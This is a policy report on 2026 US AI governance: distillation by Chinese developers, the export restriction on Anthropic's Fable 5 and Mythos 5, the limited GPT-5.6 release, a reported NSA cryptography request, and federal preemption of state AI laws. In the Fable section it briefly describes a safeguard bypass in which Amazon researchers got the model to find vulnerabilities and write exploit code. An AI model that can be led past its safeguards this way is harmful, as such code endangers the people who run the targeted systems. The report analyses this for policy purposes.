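OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its models' output to build competitors, and Anthropic's forbid it without permission. A company can close the accounts of anyone who breaks its terms, but Anthropic found one reseller network that was running more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced those it lost. The company could also sue, but it would have to prove who was behind the reseller, show what it had lost, and collect the money from a business with most of its assets in China.

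**Computer-crime and trade-secret law.** The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes people who enter a computer system without authorisation or go beyond the access they have. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that someone with valid access does not violate the Act merely by using that access for a forbidden purpose. A distiller with a genuine paid account could rely on that ruling. Prosecutors would have a better case against a distiller who used false identities or came back after a ban, but if that person were in China, the United States has no extradition treaty to invoke. Toner thinks distillation might count as taking trade secrets if it lets a rival recreate a company's training data. The distiller could respond that the company sells the model's answers to the public, but this defence is weaker if the distiller used deceptive prompts to extract hidden reasoning.

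**Export restrictions on named companies.** The Commerce Department can put a company on the Entity List, its list of restricted buyers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote in July that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" for covert distillation amounting to theft, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). The administration has been reluctant to list the main Chinese developers. Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that a government panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms by June, but officials held off to avoid friction with Beijing. In November the government listed Alibaba's Singapore unit, Apex, but for its links to the chip buyer Megaspeed, not for distillation. Alibaba denies that Apex diverted chips, according to Stanciuc's *US blacklists Alibaba's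 Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties* (2026).

Putting a distiller on a government restriction list would punish it but might not stop it. The Commerce Department has long held that using software on an American server is not an export, and Osmonbekov (2026) noted in Fortune that export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation at scale. Treasury sanctions can forbid Americans from doing any business with a company, but a developer cannot refuse a sanctioned customer it doesn't recognise.

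Fudan University in Shanghai, in its account of the dispute, describes broad support from both American parties for action in Congress. A statute could make some distillation illegal, but Congress would have to define the offense so that it didn't cover academics or American start-ups that train on other companies' models. Toner warned the Senate against measures aimed only at distillation, because they might restrict how American companies sell their products or draw attention away from the theft of weights. As a smaller step, she proposed that the Justice Department issue guidance that American developers may lawfully share information about distillers. They already share some, but their lawyers advise them to limit it for fear of antitrust claims.

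### How much distillation explains

A U.S. official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. When Commerce Department officials complained at a meeting in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials replied that distillation was a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but promised nothing specific. Distillation is a standard technique, but that does not excuse the use of false accounts or settle how much American models contributed to Chinese ones.

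The volume of data suggests that the benefit differs widely between companies. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens from Claude. A comparable dataset used for Olmo 3 had 20 billion tokens, so the amount collected from Claude was enough to make a real difference. He considered DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. That may be slightly too confident, because at the top of his range those exchanges come to 3.75 billion tokens, and Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion can be enough to distil R1. But in some of the exchanges DeepSeek asked Claude only to grade answers, which yields less to train on.

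Epoch AI also tentatively guesses that distillation can make a developer's computing power go several times further. That is not enough to make up for a tenfold shortage, and in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.AI combined. A fourfold saving, for example, would reduce a tenfold gap to two and a half times. By this estimate, distillation could still be the largest single help to Chinese developers. Their net advantage is smaller, however, because American companies also distil their own best models.

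Distillation also helps less with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training rewards its successes. The student has to learn from its own attempts, and generating them takes most of the computing. Lambert expects distillation to matter less as developers rely more on reinforcement learning. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) likewise argues that Chinese progress would not slow greatly without distillation.

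It is also unclear whether the gap between American and Chinese models has narrowed much. Measurements since 2024 show it going up and down, and Epoch AI found it roughly constant. Distillation may have done more to keep Chinese developers from falling further behind as American companies built larger data centres than to help them catch up. Anthropic makes a related argument in defence of export controls. It says much of China's progress came from American models, so people are wrong to take that progress as proof that the controls have failed. Yet the controls also make distillation more attractive. Lambert describes it as an easier way to get more computing power than smuggling tens of thousands of chips.

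Z.AI missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, partly because improved American safeguards had made distillation harder, according to an unnamed person cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The same person said that new limits on renting chips abroad could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. A delay of several months would be large compared with an American lead of three to eight months, but the report does not separate the effects of the safeguards and the chip limits. Z.AI did release a smaller model, GLM-5.4, in the meantime. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, but that forecast does not concern distillation.

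## Restrictions and pressure without a licensing law

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law to restrict Anthropic's two newest models, and Anthropic switched them off worldwide. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the release of its own new models because White House officials asked it to. No statute requires a licence to release an AI model, and Executive Order 14409 bars treating its voluntary review as a licence. But critics on the left and the right argue that developers of the most capable models now need the government's permission in practice.

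### The parts of a licence

A licence is official permission to do something that the law otherwise forbids. A licensing system usually has five parts:

- a rule against acting without permission
- criteria that an applicant can read in advance
- a deadline for the decision
- a penalty for going ahead without permission
- a way to appeal a refusal

A bar owner who wants to sell alcohol can typically look up the criteria, get an answer within a set time and appeal a refusal. Although the licence requirement and the penalty for breaking it restrict the owner, the criteria, deadline and appeal mostly restrict officials, who could otherwise more easily favour a friend's bar or leave a rival's application unanswered.

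A de facto licence exists when no law requires permission to release a model but developers wait for it anyway. A delay alone is weak evidence of such a licence, because a developer may delay a release to finish its own safety tests or to please a large customer. Critics also have to show that the developer is waiting because it fears what the government would do if it released the model without permission.

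### How Anthropic came to withdraw Claude Fable 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable was for the general public and blocked most requests that looked like hacking. Mythos had fewer restrictions and went only to selected organisations for defensive work. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that before the launch, it had spent thousands of hours with the U.S. government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers trying to get around Fable's safeguards. Freifeld reported for Reuters that, according to a person close to the company, the government had also approved the release.

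Researchers at Amazon then found a way past one safeguard. By Anthropic's account, the method amounted to asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Fable identified several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of their report, and The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had taken his concerns to the White House. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export bureau, BIS, would not confirm this to a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the department had acted on its evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call.

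Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. Anthropic now needed a licence before it could give either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times (2026). The law firm Spencer Fane, which later represented a customer suing over the letter, wrote in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone, including American citizens, whom the letter did not restrict. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

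Lutnick wrote that there was an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models or obtain them through diversion. According to Anthropic, he gave no details of how this might happen, and officials offered only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. The company objected that the flaws were minor and already known. It argued that recalling a model over such a bypass would essentially halt new releases if the same standard applied to every developer.

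Anthropic later tested the claim that other models could do the same. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. If these tests are right, the bypass gave a Chinese military hacker no help beyond what a Chinese model could already provide. Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in that result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, supported its position in an open letter on 14 June.

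The government's own assessment is harder to judge. Kessler told the committee that CAISI, the department's testing unit, was responsible for assessing models. Yet Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers had tested both the original and later safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. CAISI may have reached that view only after the restriction, or officials may have had intelligence that the testers lacked.

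### How the restriction ended

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which the law firm Mayer Brown describes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The letter exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but did not change the requirement for Fable. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and users regained access to Fable on 1 July.

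Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. It blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also interrupts harmless coding work more often.

Anthropic also promised to give agencies earlier access to future models and their safeguards, assign staff to work with government testers, report serious bypasses quickly and set aside computing power for official research. According to DW, Lutnick wrote that he had lifted the restrictions after the company agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively. Bove (2026) reported that he publicly described the two weeks of work as ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with U.S. interests. Alignment with U.S. interests is a much broader standard than fixing a single bypass, and a developer could hardly know in advance whether its model met it.

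After all export restrictions on Mythos 5 had ended, Anthropic wrote that it was still coordinating with the government to widen access to the model among its American and foreign partners.

### Whether export law reached that far

Lutnick relied on two legal powers. One comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used this power before, according to the Miami Herald. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence users in certain countries.

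One problem is the restriction's breadth. The regulation applies to military intelligence users in a few countries, but Lutnick's letter covered every foreign national, including civilians in allied countries such as Canada. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give some basis for concern about foreign spies, but finds no precedent for using the regulation this way.

It is also doubtful that letting someone use a model counts as exporting it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user sends a prompt and receives an answer without seeing the model's weights, design or source code. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology alone is not a "release" of it, which is consistent with its older opinions on cloud computing.

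The Commerce Department could respond that access gives away some of the technology by making distillation possible. The essay compares this to ordinary software. A skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, but the regulations do not treat showing that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The analogy is good but imperfect, because distilling a model at scale may be much more practical than reconstructing a large program.

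The essay also discusses law professor Alan Rozenshtein's theory that a single answer from a model might be controlled technology if it contained information needed to develop a controlled product. This would avoid the argument about access, since the user plainly receives the answer. But Lutnick restricted the models themselves and did not identify any controlled product that their answers would help someone make.

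Mayer Brown also points to the Remote Access Security Act, a pending bill that would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items, and argues that Congress would not need to grant this power if BIS already had it. This argument is suggestive at most, since legislators sometimes pass a law to settle doubt about existing law.

No court has answered these questions. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and asked a judge to cancel the restriction, as Mayer Brown and The Next Web (2026) reported. It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Without a ruling, the government could send another such letter, and the company that received it would have to decide within hours whether to obey.

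### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI began showing officials its next models before Anthropic's withdrawal. On 24 June its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed them with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved them. The National Cyber Director's office and the White House science office asked OpenAI to limit the initial release to a small group of government-approved partners. In *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), Axios called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. An unnamed source said officials acted because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and they wanted to be sure of its safeguards.

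The preview began on 26 June with around 20 companies. Quartz (2026) reported that Altman told employees the government was approving access "customer by customer". The law firm Steptoe noted that the list was not public and that other organisations had no way to apply. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that this kind of process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from users, cyber defenders and foreign partners. The company accepted the process because it thought this was the strongest path to a wider release within weeks.

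The limit applied to all three versions, from the flagship Sol to the cheap Luna. OpenAI judged that even Sol fell short of the company's "critical" level for hacking. It described the middle version, Terra, as competitive with GPT-5.5, which was already on sale, so holding back Terra seems to have denied customers a lower price more than a new level of general ability. But all three versions got better at exploiting software flaws when they had more time to reason, which gave officials some grounds for testing the cheaper ones too.

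OpenAI released the models to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. The company said it had received a green light from government leaders, according to Smillie (2026), in *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.* Altman did not specify what OpenAI changed during the talks. He called government testing good "as long as the process is understandable, fair and quick", and expected the next round to go more smoothly.

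In Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), a White House official rejected the description, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model. This is legally correct, but it is hard to reconcile with an account in which officials chose the customers and the developer waited to hear from them.

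### The reported request to pause cryptography research

The government also reportedly tried to influence what developers study before they have a product to release. Encryption protects bank logins and private messages with mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve in a practical amount of time. If AI finds a faster method, an attacker can break the encryption even when the software has no bugs.

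The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research and to confine any further work to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). Axios' Jim VandeHei (2026, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*) added that the companies had not broken the encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power, and that some intelligence officials feared China would steal the work. VandeHei could not establish whether every company had paused.

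The two companies described their findings in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026). While testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some widely used encryption. The companies promptly told the government, restricted access to the findings and do not plan to publish their methods. The weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are newer forms of encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies aim to move their own systems to these standards by mid-2027.

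The companies announced no pause. They justified their research as a way to give defenders time, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate work would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, supported the companies' cooperation as essential to "America's commercial leadership and our national security". On 8 December the NSA disputed the reports, saying it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

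The discoveries and the consultation are established, but the account of the request to pause comes from unnamed sources. If the NSA did ask, the reporting does not indicate that it cited a law requiring the companies to agree.

### Purchasing power as leverage

As a customer, the government can also put pressure on developers. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Defense Department in July 2025. Anthropic's terms prohibited the department from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department, which the administration calls the Department of War, to require "any lawful use" language in AI contracts.

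Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him three days to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply-chain risk, and on 6 March the department ordered Claude removed within 180 days. These dates come from Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), which summarises a later court opinion.

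The restrictions also apply to defence contractors when they do Pentagon work. An aircraft maker that uses Claude throughout its business would have to separate its Pentagon work or find another model for it. The exclusion can therefore cost Anthropic much more than its own contract.

Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because the department had used two legal designations. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one of them unlawful. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for finding a national security risk covered by the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The appeals court did not overturn the San Francisco decision, but its ruling left a valid ground for the exclusion. Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering further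 review, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

The dispute was about an American company's published terms of use, although people usually associate supply-chain risk with a foreign supplier that might plant a hidden function in its equipment. In *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the Computer and Communications Industry Association objects that the court has broadened the conduct that can count as a risk and left contractors less certain of their position. The department also has a serious argument, because a commander who relies on a model needs to know that the supplier will not refuse a lawful operation halfway through.

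Other purchasing conditions concern what models write. Executive Order 14319, of July 2025, requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. If an agency ends a contract because the vendor broke these terms, the vendor may have to pay for removing the model. A developer may sell a different version to everyone else, but maintaining two versions costs money, so the federal conditions could also affect the version the public gets.

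The government's refusal to use Anthropic as a supplier did not bar the company from releasing products, and it kept selling Claude to other customers. But the same administration also controls exports, and Lutnick's letter went to the company already in conflict with the Pentagon. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* reports speculation that the government had singled Anthropic out. Dean Ball, an AI policy expert who had worked in the administration, could not tell whether the letter was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular" or extreme caution about national security. OpenAI's experience two weeks later suggests that officials worried about hacking ability in general, although they made only a request of OpenAI after giving Anthropic an order backed by criminal penalties.

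### The argument that review has become a licence

Adam Conner, who leads technology policy at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, makes the fullest case. He concedes that no single step created a licensing system and argues that the steps together did. His reasoning can be set out as four premises:

1. The government can take a model off the market at short notice, as it did with Fable.
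2. Other developers have seen this and expect that it could happen to them.
3. They therefore comply with requests that are voluntary on paper, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6.
4. Through those requests, officials decide which safeguards are good enough, who gets a model early and when the public can have it.

If all four are true, the government exercises the main powers of a licensing authority, whatever the order calls the process.

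The first premise is sound in practice, although the power behind it is legally doubtful. The best evidence for the second is Kessler's answer when a congressman asked what would make the next developer come forward voluntarily. He said that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models", and that developers tempted to bypass the June order's process now knew this. He thus linked the voluntary review to the possibility of receiving one of the letters that his agency can send.

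The third premise is weaker. OpenAI was already working with officials before the Fable letter, so fear of similar treatment cannot explain all of its cooperation. The Fable case also does not show the government punishing a developer for avoiding review, since Anthropic had tested the model with officials and reportedly had their approval. A developer could conclude from this that cooperation offers little protection. But OpenAI said publicly that it disliked the limited preview, and it accepted the preview as the best way to a wider release, which suggests it expected trouble if it refused.

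GPT-5.6 provides the clearest public evidence for the fourth premise. Officials approved customers, and OpenAI changed its product during the talks and described the outcome as a green light. VandeHei reported in December that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models", and he compared the NSA's role to a secret regulatory regime. If he is right, the practice extends well beyond the two known cases, but he did not name the models or explain what happened when officials rejected one.

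The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reaches the same conclusion and adds a criticism. It argues that the order established an involuntary system of pre-approval, and that nobody knows what a developer must do to get approval. Even the administration, it says, had no settled idea of which safeguards would make it comfortable with the release of a model as capable as Mythos. The post was published on 26 June, before officials finished the review framework. They may have clearer standards now, but the framework's text is not public, so developers who have not been shown it cannot check.

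The table applies the five parts of a licence to the three interventions.

| Part of a licence | Fable 5 letter | GPT-5.6 request | Reported cryptography request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | Legally required to give foreign nationals access | Not legally required, but OpenAI waited | Not legally required, as far as is known |
| Published criteria | None for these models | None | None known |
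| Deadline | None; in force "until further notice" | None | None known |
| Penalty | Civil and criminal | None stated | None stated |
| Appeal | A customer sued, then dropped the case | No formal decision to appeal | No formal decision to appeal |

Only the Fable letter legally required a licence, but the GPT-5.6 request had a similar effect on the release. In both cases, the developer faced the restrictions of licensing with almost none of the usual protections. Anthropic objects along these lines. It accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts.

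### The case that no licence exists

The administration's defenders can cite the order's no-licensing clause to rebut the claim that the review itself is compulsory. The clause does not rebut Conner's argument about the export power, which the order leaves intact.

The argument that developers cooperate by choice is stronger. Developers have their own reasons to release dangerous models slowly. Anthropic held back an earlier Mythos model before the order existed, and a company whose product helps criminals empty bank accounts would face lawsuits and lose customers. Government testers may also find problems that a company's own staff missed. OpenAI described its preview as voluntary, and Fortune (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's position. The best evidence for this view would be a developer that refused a request and released a strong hacking model without consequences, but no such case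 is publicly known.

A general licence for releasing AI models would need a statute, because an executive order alone cannot bind companies. The export laws cover transfers to foreign countries and foreign people, and Lutnick's letter did not forbid Anthropic to serve American citizens. A developer that could verify nationality quickly might keep its domestic service running under a similar restriction. The reporting power Biden used does cover domestic activity, but it only lets the government ask questions, not block a release. A court might also apply the Supreme Court's rule that agencies need clear authorisation from Congress to decide matters of vast economic and political significance.

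This shows that the administration lacks a secure legal basis for licensing, but licensing may still exist in practice, because a company may obey a demand it could defeat in court. A lawsuit takes months, and the best model can be overtaken within weeks. Anthropic complied the same evening and spent the next two weeks negotiating. The only lawsuit over Fable ended before a judge could rule.

"De facto licence" therefore seems a fair description of what happened to GPT-5.6 in June and July. It is less certain that the term fits every frontier release since then, because there is so little public evidence. The order also allows a less secretive approach. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could identify the abilities that worry it and publish them in a temporary category on the export control list. All developers would then know the threshold, although it would still be unclear whether remote access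 is an export.

Conner wants the government to keep the power to intervene. He accepts that another administration might also have acted against Mythos, and asks Congress to give the government a temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts. Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, also complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies.

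### Security gained and customers lost

The security case for the Fable letter depends on whether the letter kept a dangerous ability from rivals. Anthropic found that the bypass exposed nothing like the full hacking ability of Mythos. If it had, even a short interruption could have been worthwhile. The letter also took Mythos away from defenders who were using it to find flaws in their own systems, and Lutnick waited two weeks before letting selected partners have it back. The identifiable security gain is a better classifier, which Anthropic might have built after an ordinary warning.

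Restricting a stronger model would protect against misuse only briefly. Schneier on Security's *The Anthropic “Fable” Saga Proves* (2026) assumes that other leading models are at most a few months behind and open ones less than a year, so a ban can only delay the problem. The delay can still be useful if selected defenders have the model in the meantime. The GPT-5.6 preview suits this purpose better than the Fable letter did, but it reached only around 20 companies, a small share of the organisations that attackers might target.

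The direct delays were short compared with the American lead, which is three to eight months when measured by the ability of public models. Fable was unavailable for 18 days, and GPT-5.6 reached the public 13 days after its preview. The developers also kept the models and could continue their research. The ban on Anthropic's foreign employees was a more serious risk to the lead because it kept some of the people who build the models from working with the newest ones.

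The effect on foreign sales is harder to assess. Fable had been on sale for only three days, so few customers depended on it, and they could return to Anthropic's older models. But customers learned that the United States could cut off an American model in an evening, and that citizens of allied countries would lose access along with everyone else. Britain's prime minister reportedly asked for an exemption for British people and companies, without success. Anthropic has agreed to provide Claude to 50,000 employees of the Indian company Tata Consultancy Services in 56 countries, and such a customer has good reason to keep a substitute ready. A downloaded Chinese open-weight model is an obvious choice because no government can switch it off remotely. There is no public figure for how many customers have made such plans, so damage to American market share is plausible but has not been measured.

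The security argument is stronger in the cryptography case. A method for breaking common encryption would help any foreign intelligence service that stole it, and most organisations will need years to replace their systems. Keeping the methods secret and limiting who can work on them protects against theft. Stopping the research is riskier because, if Chinese researchers are working on the same mathematics, a pause could leave the United States unaware of a weakness they have already found.

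## One national rulebook: state laws and the bills in Congress

Congress has passed no law on frontier models, so some states have written their own. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act is due to follow on 1 January 2027. President Trump wants one national standard to replace such laws because he thinks 50 sets of rules would slow American companies competing with foreign rivals. Since he can't cancel a state law by executive order, his administration is using lawsuits, funding conditions and federal agencies while asking Congress for a statute.

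### How federal law displaces state law

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. The Constitution makes federal law supreme, so judges must refuse to apply a state law that conflicts with a valid federal one. Congress can preempt state law explicitly, by listing what states may no longer regulate. Courts can also infer preemption if a company could not obey both laws, if the state law obstructs Congress's goals, or if federal rules are so thorough that they leave no room for state rules.

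A federal agency's regulation can also preempt state law, but only if Congress gave the agency power over the subject. An executive order cannot do this alone, because the president has no authority over state legislatures. JD Supra's *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* contrasts Trump's approach with the Airline Deregulation Act, in which Congress stopped states from regulating air fares. Under Trump's order, the government has to sue and persuade a court to block a state law. Developers have to obey the law until a court blocks it or Congress acts.

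Congress has had chances to block state AI laws. In July 2025 senators voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on those laws from a budget bill. Supporters then turned to the annual defence bill. On 26 November members of Congress wrote to the leaders of both chambers to oppose adding a moratorium to it, in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Matsui (2025), a California Democrat. Trump signed his order 15 days later.

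### The order of 11 December 2025

Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), describes the country as "in a race with adversaries for supremacy". Trump wrote in it that state laws create a patchwork that is hard to comply with, especially for start-ups, that some force ideological bias into models, and that some regulate business beyond the state's borders. The order's policy is to sustain American dominance through a "minimally burdensome" national framework.

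The order gave the attorney general 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force, whose only job is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with this policy. The attorney general created it on 9 January 2026 in a memo to Justice Department staff, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), which repeats the order's arguments about dominance and the patchwork of state laws.

The best-documented federal challenge since then concerns Colorado. Its law SB24-205 requires companies to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" by AI systems that help make important decisions, such as whom to hire or lend to. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 9 April to stop the law before it took effect on 30 June, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. The federal government joined the case two weeks later. The law firm Proskauer thought this was the first time since the order that the government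 had tried to invalidate a state AI law, and noted that Colorado was already considering amending or delaying it. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reported that the Justice Department did not respond when asked whether the case was part of the Task Force's work.

The case does little to test the argument about American leadership. The Justice Department argued that Colorado's law violates the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection because it makes companies prevent unintentional differences in outcome between groups and exempts some discrimination meant to increase diversity. A court could agree without deciding whether state laws burden interstate commerce. Such a ruling would be of little use against SB 53, which has nothing to do with discrimination.

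The order also suggests grounds for a legal challenge that could apply to SB 53. One is that a state may not unduly burden interstate commerce. But in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California law on the treatment of pigs even though most of the affected farms were in other states. Like that law, SB 53 treats Californian and out-of-state companies the same, so a claim based only on its national effects would probably fail.

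A free-speech challenge looks more promising, because SB 53 forces companies to publish information. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. A developer could argue that how to handle catastrophic risk is as contested as how to handle hate speech. California could answer that test results and security measures are facts about a product, which governments have long required companies to disclose.

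### The order's other tools

The Commerce Department had until 11 March 2026 to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. At a minimum, the list had to identify laws that make models alter truthful answers and laws that may compel disclosures in violation of the Constitution. The list has no legal force of its own, so a company that ignored a listed law would still face the state's penalties. It matters because other parts of the order depend on it. However, the Task Force can also sue over laws that are not on the list, since listed laws are only some of its possible targets under the order.

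A state with a listed law can lose federal money. The order told Commerce to make such states ineligible for some funds from the Broadband Equity Access and Deployment Program, a $42 billion effort that Congress created in 2021 to extend high-speed internet. The restriction covers "non-deployment" funds, which are for purposes other than building networks. Agencies also had to consider adding conditions to their other discretionary grants. Under such conditions, a state could keep its AI law but would have to promise not to enforce it while receiving the money.

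The legal objection is that Congress controls federal spending. The Supreme Court requires conditions on federal money to be clear when states accept it, and Congress did not mention state AI laws when it created the broadband programme. The order applies the restriction only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law", which is a partial concession to this objection. The threat may still influence a legislature considering a new law, because a state that sues has to plan its budget before the case is decided.

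The order requires the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone, broadcasting and other communications networks, to open a proceeding within 90 days of the publication of Commerce's list. The FCC must consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws, but the order does not require it to adopt one. Such a standard would come closer to replacing SB 53 than the order's other tools because it would cover the same subject. To adopt it, the FCC would need a statute that gives it power over AI developers. In 2019 a federal appeals court threw out the FCC's blanket ban on state net neutrality rules because the commission had not shown that Congress authorized it to impose one. The FCC's claim to regulate how developers test AI models would be weaker than its claim in that case, because it already regulates internet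 networks in some respects.

The order gave the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) until 11 March to explain when federal consumer law preempts state rules on what models write. The theory is that when a state requires a model to change a truthful answer, it forces the developer to deceive customers, which federal law forbids. An FTC policy statement gives only the commission's reading of the law, and courts can disagree. The theory also does not apply to SB 53, which does not regulate a model's answers.

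The order also directed two White House advisers to draft a recommendation for Congress, and the administration released its legislative framework in March. The advisers could not propose preempting lawful state rules on child safety, data-centre infrastructure or state governments' own use of AI. These exceptions limit only the recommendation, so the Task Force can still sue over a state's child-safety law.

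### What California and New York require

Both states use computing power to decide which models are covered, with the same threshold as Biden's reporting rule, 10^26 operations. They place the strictest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Must publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Much the same |
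| Must report | Serious safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Serious safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Reports go to | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Enforcer | State attorney general | State attorney general |

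In its framework, a large developer explains how it tests for catastrophic risks, what results would lead it to add safeguards, and how it protects its model weights. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The developer writes its own framework but must then follow it, and the state can fine a developer that does not. SB 53 thus makes a voluntary promise enforceable without setting a safety standard that every company must meet. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

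Neither California nor New York requires developers to get permission before releasing a model. Earlier proposals were stricter. In 2024 California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down, and before finalizing its law, New York dropped a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), found that across the states, the strictest bills failed and modest ones that resembled existing industry practice became law.

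Illinois is the third state with a law of this kind. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the Illinois bill passed shortly before members of Congress released their own draft in June.

The computing threshold leaves a large gap. OpenAI might not have owed California a report on GPT-5, which probably fell below it.

### The argument that a patchwork helps China

The order's case for one rulebook rests on three claims:

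1. Following 50 sets of state rules costs a developer more than following one federal set.
2. The extra cost slows the development or release of American models.
3. Slower American releases help China narrow the gap.

Complying with several sets of rules costs more than complying with one, because even similar laws can use different deadlines and definitions, and lawyers have to check them all. A developer that discovers a serious incident at noon on a Monday has until noon on Thursday to tell New York but 15 days to tell California. It can, however, investigate once and send both states the same facts by Thursday. The second law therefore adds much less cost than the first, and the patchwork consists of three states' laws rather than 50.

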